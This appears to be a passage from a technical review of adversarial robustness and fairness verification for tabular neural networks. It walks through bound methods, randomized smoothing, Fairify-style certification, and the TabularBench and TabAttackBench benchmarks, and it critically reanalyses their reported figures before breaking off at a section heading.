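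A large network has too many slopes to list, so a quicker method multiplies one factor per layer. Under an L∞ budget of ε, each hidden unit of the loan scorer moves by at most 2ε, because it adds or subtracts two inputs. ReLU never enlarges a change, and the score combines two hidden units, so the score moves by at most 4ε. Using L = 4 instead of L = 2 halves the certified distance to 0.05. These products grow quickly with depth. With four layers and a factor of 4 in each, a margin of 0.2 would certify an income change of only about $31.

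Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate the constant from a sample instead. They measure the gradient's length at random points near the row, then use extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) to estimate the greatest length in that neighbourhood. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives their score, CLEVER. The score is an estimate of a safe distance, not a certified one, because the random points may miss the place where the gradient is longest.

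Goodfellow (2018) argues in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample passes a network's inputs through a staircase function, which rounds each one to one of a fixed set of values. The slope is then zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER rates the model as highly robust, although the network is as sensitive as before. CLEVER is only meant for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with steep, narrow ramps. The new function meets the condition, and the random points CLEVER samples still almost always miss the ramps.

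Tabular pipelines often contain such a staircase. For example, if a lender rounds debt ratios to whole percentage points before scoring, CLEVER would give a meaningless result for the pipeline as a whole.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation pushes a range of values through the network, one layer at a time. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it takes the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. The lowest value comes from the opposite choices. For the loan applicant and an L∞ budget ε of up to 0.1, the ranges are:

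| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Income x1 | 0.6 − ε | 0.6 + ε |
| Debt ratio x2 | 0.2 − ε | 0.2 + ε |
| h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.4 − 2ε | 0.4 + 2ε |
| h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.6) | 0.2 − 2ε | 0.2 + 2ε |
| Score h1 − h2 | 0.2 − 4ε | 0.2 + 4ε |

The score is at least 0.2 − 4ε, so the applicant keeps her loan for any ε below 0.05. Her true flip distance is 0.1, twice what this bound guarantees.

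The gap arises because the method ignores that both hidden units take the same income as input. At ε = 0.05, h1 is lowest when her income is $2,000 below its recorded value, and h2 is highest when her income is $2,000 above it. The bound combines these two extremes, as if she had both incomes at once. The lowest score any single applicant in this range can have is 0.1, well above the threshold.

For ε between 0.05 and 0.1, the method therefore returns "undecided" even though no flip exists. A low certified share can mean either that the network is fragile or that the bound is loose.

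### Exact verification

Tracking the inputs that both units share gives a tighter bound. Let the applicant's income be 0.6 + a and her debt ratio be 0.2 + b, with a and b between −ε and ε. While both units are active, h1 = 0.4 + a − b and h2 = 0.2 + a + b, so the score is 0.2 − 2b. Income cancels before the minimum is taken, so the score is at least 0.2 − 2ε. This certifies every ε below 0.1, which closes the gap. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool whose "star sets" work similarly. Each set is a central point plus multiples of shared directions, with linear limits on the multiples.

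The algebra gets harder when a unit may be either on or off. Suppose the lender wants to know whether the decision survives an error of up to $12,000 in income and half a percentage point in the debt ratio. Income then lies between 0.3 and 0.9 and the debt ratio between 0.15 and 0.25. The first unit is always active, but the second receives anything from −0.15 to 0.55. Interval propagation gives a lowest score of −0.5 and decides nothing. Branch and bound splits the problem in two:

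- If the second unit is active, the score is 0.6 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.1.
- If it is off, the score is x1 − x2, which is at least 0.05.

Both are above zero, so the applicant keeps her loan.

Mixed-integer programming hands these splits to a general-purpose solver. If a unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output v obeys

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·i, v ≤ z − l·(1 − i)

where i is 0 or 1. Setting i = 1 forces v = z, and setting i = 0 forces v = 0. The solver looks for the row with the lowest score. If that score is above the threshold, the row has a certificate, and if it is below, the solver has found a flip. As Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, point out for their own version, such a solver holds an upper and a lower bound at every step, so a tester who stops early still has a valid, looser bound.

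Each unit that may be on or off can double the number of cases. The loan network from *Tabular Bench*, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, could have 2^112 cases, or about 5 × 10^33. Solvers rule out most cases without checking them individually, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that the computation complete methods need in the worst case still grows exponentially with network size.

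Tumlin and colleagues compared several methods on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that read a handful of numbers. The table combines their results for two safety properties, with 20 instances each:

| Method | Proved safe | Violation found | Undecided | Ran out of time | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0 | 4 | 36 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Approximate star sets | 19 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 0.8 |
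| Exact star sets | 17 | 6 | 0 | 17 | 71 |

The exact method proved fewer instances than the approximate one because it reached the 900-second limit on 17 instances. The 71-second average must exclude those runs. It makes sense to run the approximate method first and use the exact one only on instances that remain undecided.

### What is different about tables

Tabular networks are often small enough for exact methods. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) used a mixed-integer solver to certify rows from three common data sets. Their networks had a hidden layer of 20 units, a 20-number internal representation and a linear classifier on top. The solver took an average of 0.29 seconds per row on Adult (US census records, used to predict whether income exceeds $50,000), 0.28 on German Credit and 0.35 on COMPAS (records of criminal defendants,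 used to predict whether they reoffend).

A verifier also accepts a separate range for each column, so the tester can allow $2,000 of error in income and none in the loan term, instead of limiting both with a single norm.

Exact methods also suit categorical features. The solver gets a 0-or-1 variable for each category and a rule that a feature's variables must sum to 1, so an applicant can't be 90% tenant. If only a few categories can change, the tester can try every combination instead of using the solver. For example, three housing statuses and two loan terms make six combinations, and the tester checks the numerical bounds once for each. This stops working for German Credit, which has 13 categorical features in its original form. Even with only two values each, they would give 8,192 combinations.

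The solver can also include domain constraints. Linear rules can be added directly, and Ruoss and colleagues handle "or" conditions with extra 0-or-1 variables. The instalment formula is non-linear in general, but at a fixed rate of 1% a month it becomes a choice between two linear rules, with the instalment equal to 3.32% of the amount borrowed for a 36-month loan or 2.22% for a 60-month loan.

Leaving out a rule does less harm in verification than in an attack, where it can produce prediction flips on impossible rows. A verifier that ignores the instalment formula checks all the possible rows and some impossible ones, so its certificates are still valid, but it may issue fewer of them.

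The dangerous mistake is to use a constraint that excludes rows that can occur. For example, a verifier that holds the debt ratio fixed can prove that the applicant's decision stays the same if her income falls by less than $16,000. But the lender's software recalculates the ratio, and then a fall of $3,810 is enough to flip the decision. The proof is correct under its constraint, but the lender would be wrong to rely on it. Constraints mined from data, like CaFA's, can also exclude rows that can occur.

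### Randomised smoothing and categorical features

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the weights and puts no limit on the network's size, but it certifies a different model. The smoothed model makes many noisy copies of each row, runs the original network on all of them and returns the majority decision. Let p be the probability that the network gives the majority decision on a noisy copy. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed decision cannot change within an L2 distance of

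σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.05 per feature, the loan applicant keeps her loan on 97.7% of copies. That corresponds to 2 standard deviations, so her certified distance is 0.1.

In practice, testers estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence. If none of 10,000 copies flips the prediction, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.9997. This certifies a distance of about 3.4σ, even if the boundary is much farther away.

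*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives certificates for discrete features, such as housing status, using an L0 budget, which limits how many features change.

Suppose the noise leaves a housing status unchanged with probability 0.8 and replaces it with each of the two other options with probability 0.1. A change from "rents" to "owns" then shifts the probabilities of the noisy copies:

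| Noisy copy | If she rents | If she owns |
|---|---|---|
| rents | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| lives with family | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| owns | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The tester knows only that the network grants the loan on a share p of the applicant's copies when she is a tenant. In the worst case, all the refusals fall on copies that become more common when she owns her home. If p is 0.97, the refusals could take up 0.03 of the 0.1 probability in the bottom row. The probability in that row grows eightfold when she is an owner, so refusals could rise to 0.24. Approvals would still be at least 0.76, so the majority decision would still be to grant the loan. The certificate fails once p drops to 0.9375. If two such features can change at once, the same calculation requires p to exceed about 0.992.

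Lee and colleagues also showed that certificates become stronger when the tester knows the type of the underlying model, such as a decision tree. They tested the method on images and molecules, not tables. A later method, randomized ablation, hides a random selection of features instead of replacing their values. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) called it the state of the art.

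Most tables need a certificate that covers categorical and numerical changes together, because separate certificates don't cover combined changes. A decision might survive any change of housing status, and any income error below $4,000, yet flip when both happen. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate. For a linear support vector machine on the Adult dataset, it certified L2 distances of up to 1.9 when no category could change, but none beyond 0.75 when two could. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) had already given joint certificates on tables for ensembles of one-split trees. There seem to be no comparable results for neural networks on tables.

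### Individual fairness as a robustness claim

Individual fairness requires that similar people get the same decision. The strict form requires this for any two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race. A relaxed form lets their other features differ slightly too. Individual fairness is therefore a kind of robustness where the allowed changes include any change to the protected attribute.

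A local test asks whether one applicant's decision survives all these changes. Tumlin and colleagues ran it on Adult with two networks, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and one with a single layer of 50. The table gives the share of rows certified and the average time per row:

| Allowed change | Certified (16 and 8 units) | Seconds | Certified (50 units) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
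| Protected attribute only | 89% | 0.78 | 87% | 0.72 |
| Plus 0.01 in other features | 87% | 0.89 | 86% | 2.64 |
| Plus 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 | 71% | 21.75 |
| Plus 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 | 27% | 98.70 |

The first row hardly needs a verifier, because if only sex can change, the tester can run the network once for each value and compare the outputs. Proofs become useful when continuous features can change too, since the tester can't try every possible income. They also become slow. At 98.70 seconds per applicant, checking a thousand applicants would take more than 27 hours.

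Ruoss and colleagues train networks to be easier to certify. Their encoder learns to place similar applicants close together in an internal representation, and a classifier then learns to resist small changes in that representation. They compared this with ordinary training:

| Data | Similar applicants may differ in | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: fair | Certified: ordinary | Certified: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
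| Adult | certain categories | 83.3% | 83.1% | 79.9% | 100% |
| Adult | categories and numbers | 83.3% | 81.3% | 47.5% | 97.6% |
| COMPAS | certain categories | 65.6% | 66.3% | 90.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS | categories and numbers | 65.6% | 63.7% | 30.9% | 75.6% |
| German Credit | certain categories | 76.0% | 75.5% | 88.5% | 100% |
| German Credit | categories and numbers | 76.0% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 95.5% |

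The certified shares understate fairness, probably more so for the ordinary networks. The solver is exact for the encoder and the classifier separately, but it checks the classifier on a box that contains the encodings of all similar applicants. Some points in the box match no applicant, yet a different decision at one of them can prevent certification. Part of the improvement may therefore come from smaller boxes rather than from fewer unequal decisions.

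The last row is suspect for another reason. About 70% of the people in German Credit are good risks, so a model that approved everybody would also score about 70% and would be perfectly fair by this definition.

A global test checks whether any violating pair exists among all possible applicants, including those not in the data. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) applies this test to 25 networks for Adult, German Credit and a bank-marketing data set. A standard solver working on two copies of the whole network reached an answer for only one of the 25 within 30 hours. Fairify first divides the possible applicants into regions. Within each region, it uses interval arithmetic and small solver queries to find hidden units that are always off, removes them, and runs the solver on the smaller network.

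Fairify found violations in 19 networks within 30 minutes and in three more when given an hour and smaller regions. It left three undecided and proved none fair overall. When the solver runs out of time, Fairify may also remove units that are only probably inactive. Any resulting certificate covers only the reduced network, so the developer would have to deploy that network instead of the original.

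Results for separate regions are more informative than the overall verdict. On German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute, one network with 23 units had violations in 195 of its 201 regions. Another with 24 units had them in only two, and Fairify certified the other 199. But the second network's accuracy was 70.67%, against 75.33% for the first, so it may approve nearly everybody. A violation in a region means only that at least one violating pair exists there, which gives little indication of how many real applicants are affected.

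In one counterexample from Adult, two 89-year-olds who both worked 59 hours a week got different predictions although they differed only in race. Fairify limits each feature to the range seen in the training data but has no rules linking features, so it can find violations among people who are unlikely to exist. For example, Adult records education both as a category and as a number, and a counterexample could have an education category that contradicts the number.

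The relaxed rule causes a deeper problem in a global test, which a lender can fail even if it applies the same limit to men and women. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a debt ratio of 21% or more, so a woman at 20.9% gets a loan and a man at 21.1% does not. If the rule counts them as similar, the lender fails the test. Any network that uses the debt ratio has such a pair somewhere. Fairify found violations in 21 of the 25 networks under one set of relaxed queries and in 22 under another. These violations are therefore weak evidence of discrimination.

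Benussi and colleagues limit how much the predicted probability can differ between similar people, instead of requiring the same decision. They search over all pairs within a distance ε of each other, using a measure that gives protected attributes little or no weight. The networks they certified were not given protected attributes, so they would make the same decision for any two people who differ only in those attributes, but other columns can carry much of the same information. At ε = 0.25, the bound on the difference exceeded 0.5 for every network. Because the bound is an upper limit, this doesn't prove that any similar people get opposite decisions, but it can't rule that out. Training against the worst pair lowered the bounds by orders of magnitude, but took about three hours per network on average.

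Another solution is to require stability only for confident predictions. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) does this on the Adult dataset, with networks built from logical operations such as AND and OR. The method searches for the lowest confidence above which no allowed change flips a prediction. It converts numerical features to binary digits and keeps categorical features fixed. When four or five digits per feature could change, no valid input reached the required confidence, so the guarantee did not apply to any of them.

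*FairQuant* (2024) speeds up verification by replacing Fairify's solver with symbolic intervals, which keep track of shared inputs, and by splitting a region only when the bounds leave it undecided. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from networks that Fairify has proved fair for every possible input, then tests the trained classifiers empirically. The starting networks are less accurate.

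Few certificates for tabular networks were published in 2025 and 2026, and most concern small networks and the Adult data. None seem to exist for pretrained models such as TabPFN, which rely on attention layers to compare rows or features with one another. NNV3 cannot yet verify these layers.

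## Benchmarks of networks trained for one task

A benchmark fixes the data, the attack and the scoring so that researchers can compare networks under the same conditions. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues released TabularBench, which they call the first comprehensive benchmark of this kind for tables. Each of its networks is trained from scratch on a single table, unlike tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables.

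### What TabularBench contains

Simonetto and colleagues looked for public data sets from real applications, with two classes and known relations between features. Only five qualified. In each, the attack targets one critical class:

| Data | Critical class | Rows | Features | Rules between features | Critical class's share of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | unpaid loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 20% |
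| Phishing | phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| Intensive care | patients who died | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 8.6% |
| Botnet | botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 0.7% |
| Malware | malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 54.5% |

(The paper's appendix counts ten rules for the loans and 30 for intensive care.)

The benchmark covers five architectures. TabTransformer encodes categorical features with attention, a mechanism that lets the encoding of one feature depend on the others. TabNet uses attention to select features in several steps. RLN learns how strongly to penalise its weights, which produces a sparse network. STG learns gates that can switch off whole features. VIME first trains on rows without labels. The five architectures perform similarly on clean data. On the loan data, their ROC-AUC ranges only from 0.709 to 0.722.

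Each architecture has 14 versions, which combine ordinary or adversarial training with either no synthetic data or one of six kinds. The paper reports over 200 networks in total, and its appendix gives detailed results for 270 of them, excluding malware. The attack is CAA, a gradient search followed by a genetic search, with an L2 budget of 0.5.

The detailed scores are averages over five runs. Clean accuracy does not vary between runs, so all five presumably used the same trained network. The spread between runs therefore reflects randomness in the attack, and a newly trained network of the same kind could score quite differently.

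### Scores after ordinary training

The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under CAA, in per cent:

| Data | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 69.5 / 7.9 | 68.3 / 0.0 | 67.0 / 2.4 | 66.4 / 53.6 | 67.4 / 0.4 |
| Phishing | 93.6 / 8.9 | 94.4 / 10.8 | 92.5 / 49.5 | 93.3 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 11.0 |
| Intensive care | 75.5 / 45.9 | 77.5 / 60.9 | 72.3 / 50.3 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 79.8 / 5.3 |
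| Botnet | 95.3 / 95.3 | 97.8 / 94.1 | 95.1 / 40.8 | 95.3 / 95.3 | 96.1 / 0.0 |
| Malware | 95.0 / 94.0 | 95.0 / 94.0 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 93.0 / 93.0 | 99.0 / 97.0 |

(The paper's main table gives STG 50.3% under attack on the intensive care data, the same as VIME. The 63.8% comes from the appendix and fits the average in the earlier CAA paper, so 50.3% is probably a copying error.)

Both figures cover only the critical class. On the loans, TabTransformer rejects 69.5% of those that went unpaid. A lender choosing by this figure would pick TabTransformer, although CAA flips nearly nine in ten of the network's correct decisions. STG is the most robust of the five networks. Its gates may help by leaving an attacker fewer features to exploit, but RLN is also sparse and its accuracy drops to zero under attack, so sparsity alone can't explain the difference.

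The attack hardly changes the malware scores. Simonetto and colleagues call these networks completely robust and leave them out of their experiments with synthetic data, but they do not test why the attack fails. The budget is one likely reason. Many of the features appear to record whether a program imports a particular library or function. If these features take the values 0 and 1, adding one import exceeds the budget, even though a malware author could easily do so. The search is also small for this table, since the genetic stage tries about 10,000 altered rows per program, fewer than half the number of features. Every malware score is a whole percentage, which would be expected if Simonetto and colleagues attacked only about 100 programs.

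On the botnet data, three networks lose almost no accuracy, while VIME loses more than half of its accuracy and TabNet loses all of it. CAA's gradient stage fails under the 360 rules, so these scores depend only on the genetic search. The networks that keep their accuracy may also rely on an easy pattern. Twelve of the 60 botnet networks in the appendix, from three architectures, have the same precision (98.2% of the records they flag are botnet traffic) and recall (they flag 95.3% of the botnet traffic). They probably all detect the same easily recognised group of records, which may lie far from the decision boundary.

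### Attacks that ignore the rules

Simonetto and colleagues also ran an attack that did not know the domain constraints. On the phishing data, the choice of attack reverses the ranking of the networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack ignores the rules | Attack follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
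| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

Someone who tested only with the first attack would choose RLN over STG, although RLN is far easier to fool with addresses that could exist.

Scores are high under the first attack because TabularBench counts an attack as failed if the changed row breaks a rule. On the loan data, all 70 networks score within 0.1 points of their scores on clean data, so almost every row from this attack must have broken a rule or left the decision unchanged. The comparison therefore measures how much an attacker gains by knowing the rules, not how often impossible rows would change a network's decision if nobody checked them.

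The paper concludes that under standard training there is no relation between robustness to the two attacks, but its own correlations are 0.15 on the loans, 0.22 on the botnet data, 0.46 on phishing and 0.62 on intensive care. The last two are moderate and unlikely to be due to chance. On the loans, the attack that ignored the rules did not lower accuracy, so the 0.15 is really a correlation between clean and robust accuracy.

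Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, separate the effects more cleanly by attacking the same networks in three ways: without rules, without rules but discarding impossible rows afterwards, and with the rules built into the attack. On Lending Club loans, discarding impossible rows left an average of 3.7 feasible flips. With the same budget, building in the rules and limiting the attack to features an applicant controls produced an average of 2,832.3. If the attack covered the whole test set of about 26,800 loans, the share flipped rose from almost none to more than one in ten.

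On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments, building the rules into the attack increased the number of feasible flips, but limiting the attacker to changeable features reduced it. Testers should therefore report the effects of these two restrictions separately.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training greatly improved some networks and made others much worse. The table shows the results on the loan data. Overall accuracy covers both classes, so rejecting good loans also lowers it.

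| Network | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy before → after | Overall accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 63.3% → 59.0% |
| RLN | 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 64.1% → 62.8% |
| VIME | 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 64.5% → 65.1% |
| STG | 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 64.6% → 78.8% |
| TabNet | 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 65.6% → 79.9% |

The RLN result is the most convincing. Before adversarial training, CAA flipped every correct decision on an unpaid loan. Afterward, it flipped fewer than one in ten, and RLN's overall accuracy fell by about one point. TabTransformer's robustness improved about as much, but part of its robust accuracy comes from rejecting more applicants.

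By contrast, STG and TabNet approved nearly every applicant, which raised their overall accuracy because about 80% of the loans in the test set were repaid.

In Simonetto and colleagues' table, adversarial training lowered STG's accuracy under attack on the intensive care data from 63.8% to 45.2%, although they write that it improves accuracy under attack in all cases. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the drop, because the share of STG's correct predictions that survived the attack also fell, from 82% to 72%.

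In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues found that adversarial training was the strongest defence they tested. Clipping values more than three standard deviations from the mean was unreliable. This is unsurprising, because their budget lets attacks change each feature by only 0.1 on a standardised scale, which seldom pushes a value past the clipping threshold.

### Networks that flag nearly everyone

After adversarial training, TabNet has the highest scores on the phishing data, with 99.5% clean and 91.8% robust accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 70.0%, according to the appendix, because it flags about 59% of legitimate addresses as well as almost all phishing ones. On the intensive care data, its clean accuracy is 98.4% but its overall accuracy is 10.4%, because it predicts death for nearly every patient.

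TabularBench's main test counts only critical rows, so a network that always predicts the critical class always passes. Such networks have a low Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which the appendix lists. The MCC is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth. Of the 270 networks, 42 have an MCC below 0.05, including some that always predict the critical class and some that never do.

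All 17 networks that score 100.0% under attack are among these 42. Three of them are intensive care networks trained adversarially with synthetic data from a generator called CTGAN. Their perfect scores could have meant either that they were robust or that they made the same prediction for every patient. Each has an overall accuracy of 9.0%, the share of test patients who died, so all three predict death for everyone.

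A useless network doesn't always have high accuracy under attack, though. One TabNet also predicted death for every patient, but CAA reduced its accuracy to 37.4%. Its outputs must have been close enough to the threshold for small changes in the input to push them across.

The flaw also affects the public leaderboard. In June 2024, its highest-ranked STG network for botnet data had a robust accuracy of 98.3%. By the published figures, this network detected 400 of the 407 botnet records in the test set but raised about 31,000 false alarms. An STG network with ordinary training detected 388 and raised seven false alarms. A security team would prefer the second network, but it ranked lower because its robust accuracy was 95.3%.

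Simonetto and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapses in the synthetic data. They compared loans from a generator that led to a collapse with loans from two that seemed to work properly, and found nothing that explained the collapse. TabNet seems a more likely cause. It accounts for 33 of the 42 collapsed networks, and on the loans, 13 of its 14 versions collapsed, including one trained without synthetic data.

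Many of these TabNets still rank rows well. The one trained adversarially with CTGAN on intensive care data has a ROC-AUC of 0.863, so it usually gives patients who died a higher risk score than patients who survived, but all its scores fall on the same side of the threshold. RLN and VIME with the same training have ROC-AUCs below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, so moving the threshold would not fix their predictions.

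Moving a threshold can therefore raise a network's robust accuracy without changing its weights. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold to give the same rate of false alarms before the attack. Attacking both classes would also help, although a network that always predicts the same class would still look robust on that class. FraudBench's main measure is PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.

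### Synthetic data and the 0.76 correlation

TabularBench makes synthetic rows with five generators that learn to imitate the training rows, and with Cutmix, which combines half the features of one row with half the features of another row from the same class. Every training batch contains equal numbers of real and synthetic rows. The tests use only real rows.

With ordinary training, synthetic data did little for the loan networks. TabTransformer, RLN and VIME never exceeded 10.1% under attack. Combined with adversarial training, its effect depended on the architecture:

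| Synthetic data | RLN, robust accuracy on loans | VIME, robust accuracy on loans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 10.4% |
| CTGAN | 54.3% | 76.8% |
| Cutmix | 47.0% | 52.9% |
| GOGGLE | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| TableGAN | 47.9% | 53.7% |
| TVAE | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| WGAN | 40.2% | 53.0% |

The MCCs of these 14 networks all lie between 0.22 and 0.25, so none of the networks collapsed. Every kind of synthetic data improved VIME, and all but one kind made RLN worse. Across 20 combinations of architecture and data set, Cutmix was the best choice in seven and training without synthetic data was best in four, so a developer has to test the options on each network.

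The paper recommends CTGAN for clean accuracy, but the one-class metric distorts this result too. On the loan data, STG with CTGAN and adversarial training reaches 82.0% clean accuracy and 81.2% robust accuracy, much better than any network trained without synthetic data. But it also rejects about 63% of all applicants, compared with 42% for ordinary STG.

On the phishing data, synthetic rows from TVAE raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 11.0% to 89.1% without adversarial training. But the share of legitimate addresses that TabNet flagged as phishing also rose, from about 5% to 22%, and some of the robustness gain may come from this stricter threshold.

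Simonetto and colleagues also report that adversarial training strengthens the correlation between clean and robust accuracy. The correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.76 on the loan data, from 0.19 to 0.70 on the phishing data, and from 0.03 to 0.79 on the intensive care data. These results suggest, but do not establish, that after adversarial training a developer can choose the network with the best clean accuracy and get robustness as well.

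That conclusion is too optimistic. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy minus the share of rows that the attack flips, so the two are similar whenever the attack flips few rows. Both are also measured only on unpaid loans, so a network that rejects more applicants scores higher on both. Two extreme networks also inflate the correlation. Recalculating it from the published scores gives the same 0.76 for the 29 adversarially trained loan networks with an MCC above zero, but only about 0.56 without the two that catch fewer than 16% of unpaid loans.

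### TabAttackBench

TabAttackBench, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues, compares attacks rather than defences. It measures whether each attack flips decisions and how subtle its changes are. Its 11 data sets range from 569 tumour records to a million rows of physics data. Three (Adult, Electricity and COMPAS) mix numerical and categorical features, and the other eight have only numerical features.

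The benchmark tests logistic regression, an ordinary feed-forward network, TabTransformer, and FT-Transformer, which applies attention to numerical as well as categorical features. Three of its attacks keep the perturbation within an L∞ bound. FGSM takes one step along the sign of the gradient, BIM takes several smaller steps, and PGD does the same as BIM from a random starting point. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 distance, that changes the model's prediction. Gaussian noise provides a baseline.

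The L∞ attacks were the most consistently successful. On the numerical data, FGSM often did about as well as BIM and PGD, so a single step was enough. The L2 attacks made subtler changes. The ranges below cover all four models:

| Data | Measure | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | L2 distance | 0.64–4.42 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Adult | rows flagged as outliers | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
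| COMPAS | rows flagged as outliers | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity | rows flagged as outliers | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

The L2 attacks are not subtle on every table. On the breast cancer data, 67–93% of their altered rows counted as outliers.

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks the most subtle partly because it often fails. On two data sets, it changed no features when attacking logistic regression, which makes its average change very small. Measuring distance only on successful attacks would be more informative. The success rate is also misleading because it counts rows that the model already misclassified. Logistic regression classifies 63.7% of the Higgs data correctly, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 36.3%.

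He and colleagues also conclude that PGD trades closeness to the original rows for success. On FT-Transformer and the breast cancer data, PGD moved rows by an average L2 distance of 2.11, and BIM by only 0.34. They report comparing the L∞ attacks at a common budget of 0.3. But with 30 features, each moving by at most 0.3, the L2 distance can't exceed 1.64. The distances fit the different budgets listed in the appendix, which for this network are 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM. This tenfold difference in budget probably explains much of the gap in distance between the two attacks.

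In attacks on the neural networks, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool changed almost none of the categorical columns, while PGD changed about half of them. He et al. attribute this to PGD's projection step. The random start is a more likely explanation, because it adds noise to every column, and clipping values to the range from 0 to 1 cancels about half of that noise in columns that hold 0. Most of the rows PGD produced can't be valid. The Adult dataset has eight categorical features encoded in 99 columns, and changing all eight to other valid values would alter at most 16 of those columns.

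The benchmark combines distance, number of changed features, outlier rate and sensitivity into one score to weigh an attack's success against its subtlety. Lower scores mean subtler attacks. DeepFool has the best balance by this score. FGSM, BIM and PGD are effective but conspicuous, while Carlini and Wagner's attack is subtle but only sometimes succeeds.

The combined score is a harmonic mean of four values, so the lowest one affects it most. He and colleagues chose it so that a weakness on any one measure would count, but low values are good here, so one good value can produce a good score even when the other three are bad. The separate measures are therefore a better guide. For example, an attack that changes every feature by a little, turns every row into an outlier and has a sensitivity of 0.01, as can happen on the Higgs data, would have a combined score of about 0.04, far below the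 benchmark's limit of 0.181 for a subtle attack.

### Where the two benchmarks agree and differ

In both benchmarks, models with almost the same clean accuracy differ greatly in robustness. On Adult, logistic regression, the feed-forward network and TabTransformer are all about 83% accurate, but attacks need a larger budget to fool TabTransformer than the other two.

Both benchmarks also include attacks that became weaker with a larger budget, which shows a fault in the search. In TabAttackBench, BIM's success against FT-Transformer on MiniBooNE, another physics data set, fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew. Using more, smaller steps removed the drop. CAA had a similar problem with STG on the loan data.

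Neither benchmark provides much evidence about robustness to valid changes of category. TabularBench's budget appears to exclude them, and most of the attacks in TabAttackBench do not change categorical columns.

The designs differ in most other ways:

| | TabularBench | TabAttackBench |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | networks and defences | attacks |
| Domain constraints | 7 to 360 rules per data set | none |
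| Budget | L2 of 0.5 | L∞ or L2, from 0.01 to 1 |
| Rows scored | critical class only | both classes |
| A flip on an impossible row | counts as a failed attack | counts as a success |
| Adversarial training | yes | no |

These differences explain why the two benchmarks can give opposite impressions of the same architecture. TabAttackBench describes transformers as more robust than the feed-forward network, particularly on Adult. In TabularBench, TabTransformer keeps less than 9% accuracy on the loans and phishing data. These findings don't contradict each other, because the benchmarks share no data sets and TabularBench doesn't report results for a plain feed-forward network.

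Later papers have reused parts of TabularBench. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD and CAA to pretrained networks. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses the loan data and reports an attack that fools the network about as often as earlier attacks but violates the required relations between features by much less. It measures violations of six such relations, while TabularBench lists nine or ten for the same loans. Robust accuracies on this data set are therefore comparable only when the papers enforce the same relations.

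## Pretrained tabular models and tree ensembles under the same tests

Tree ensembles and tabular foundation models are alternatives to the single-table networks in TabularBench. Tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost, are often at least as accurate as these networks. Attacking them requires a different search method because they lack the gradients used to attack networks. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, learn mostly from synthetic tables and then classify rows from a new table without retraining. They take labeled rows from that table as a second input, which an attacker can also perturb.

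### A model with two inputs

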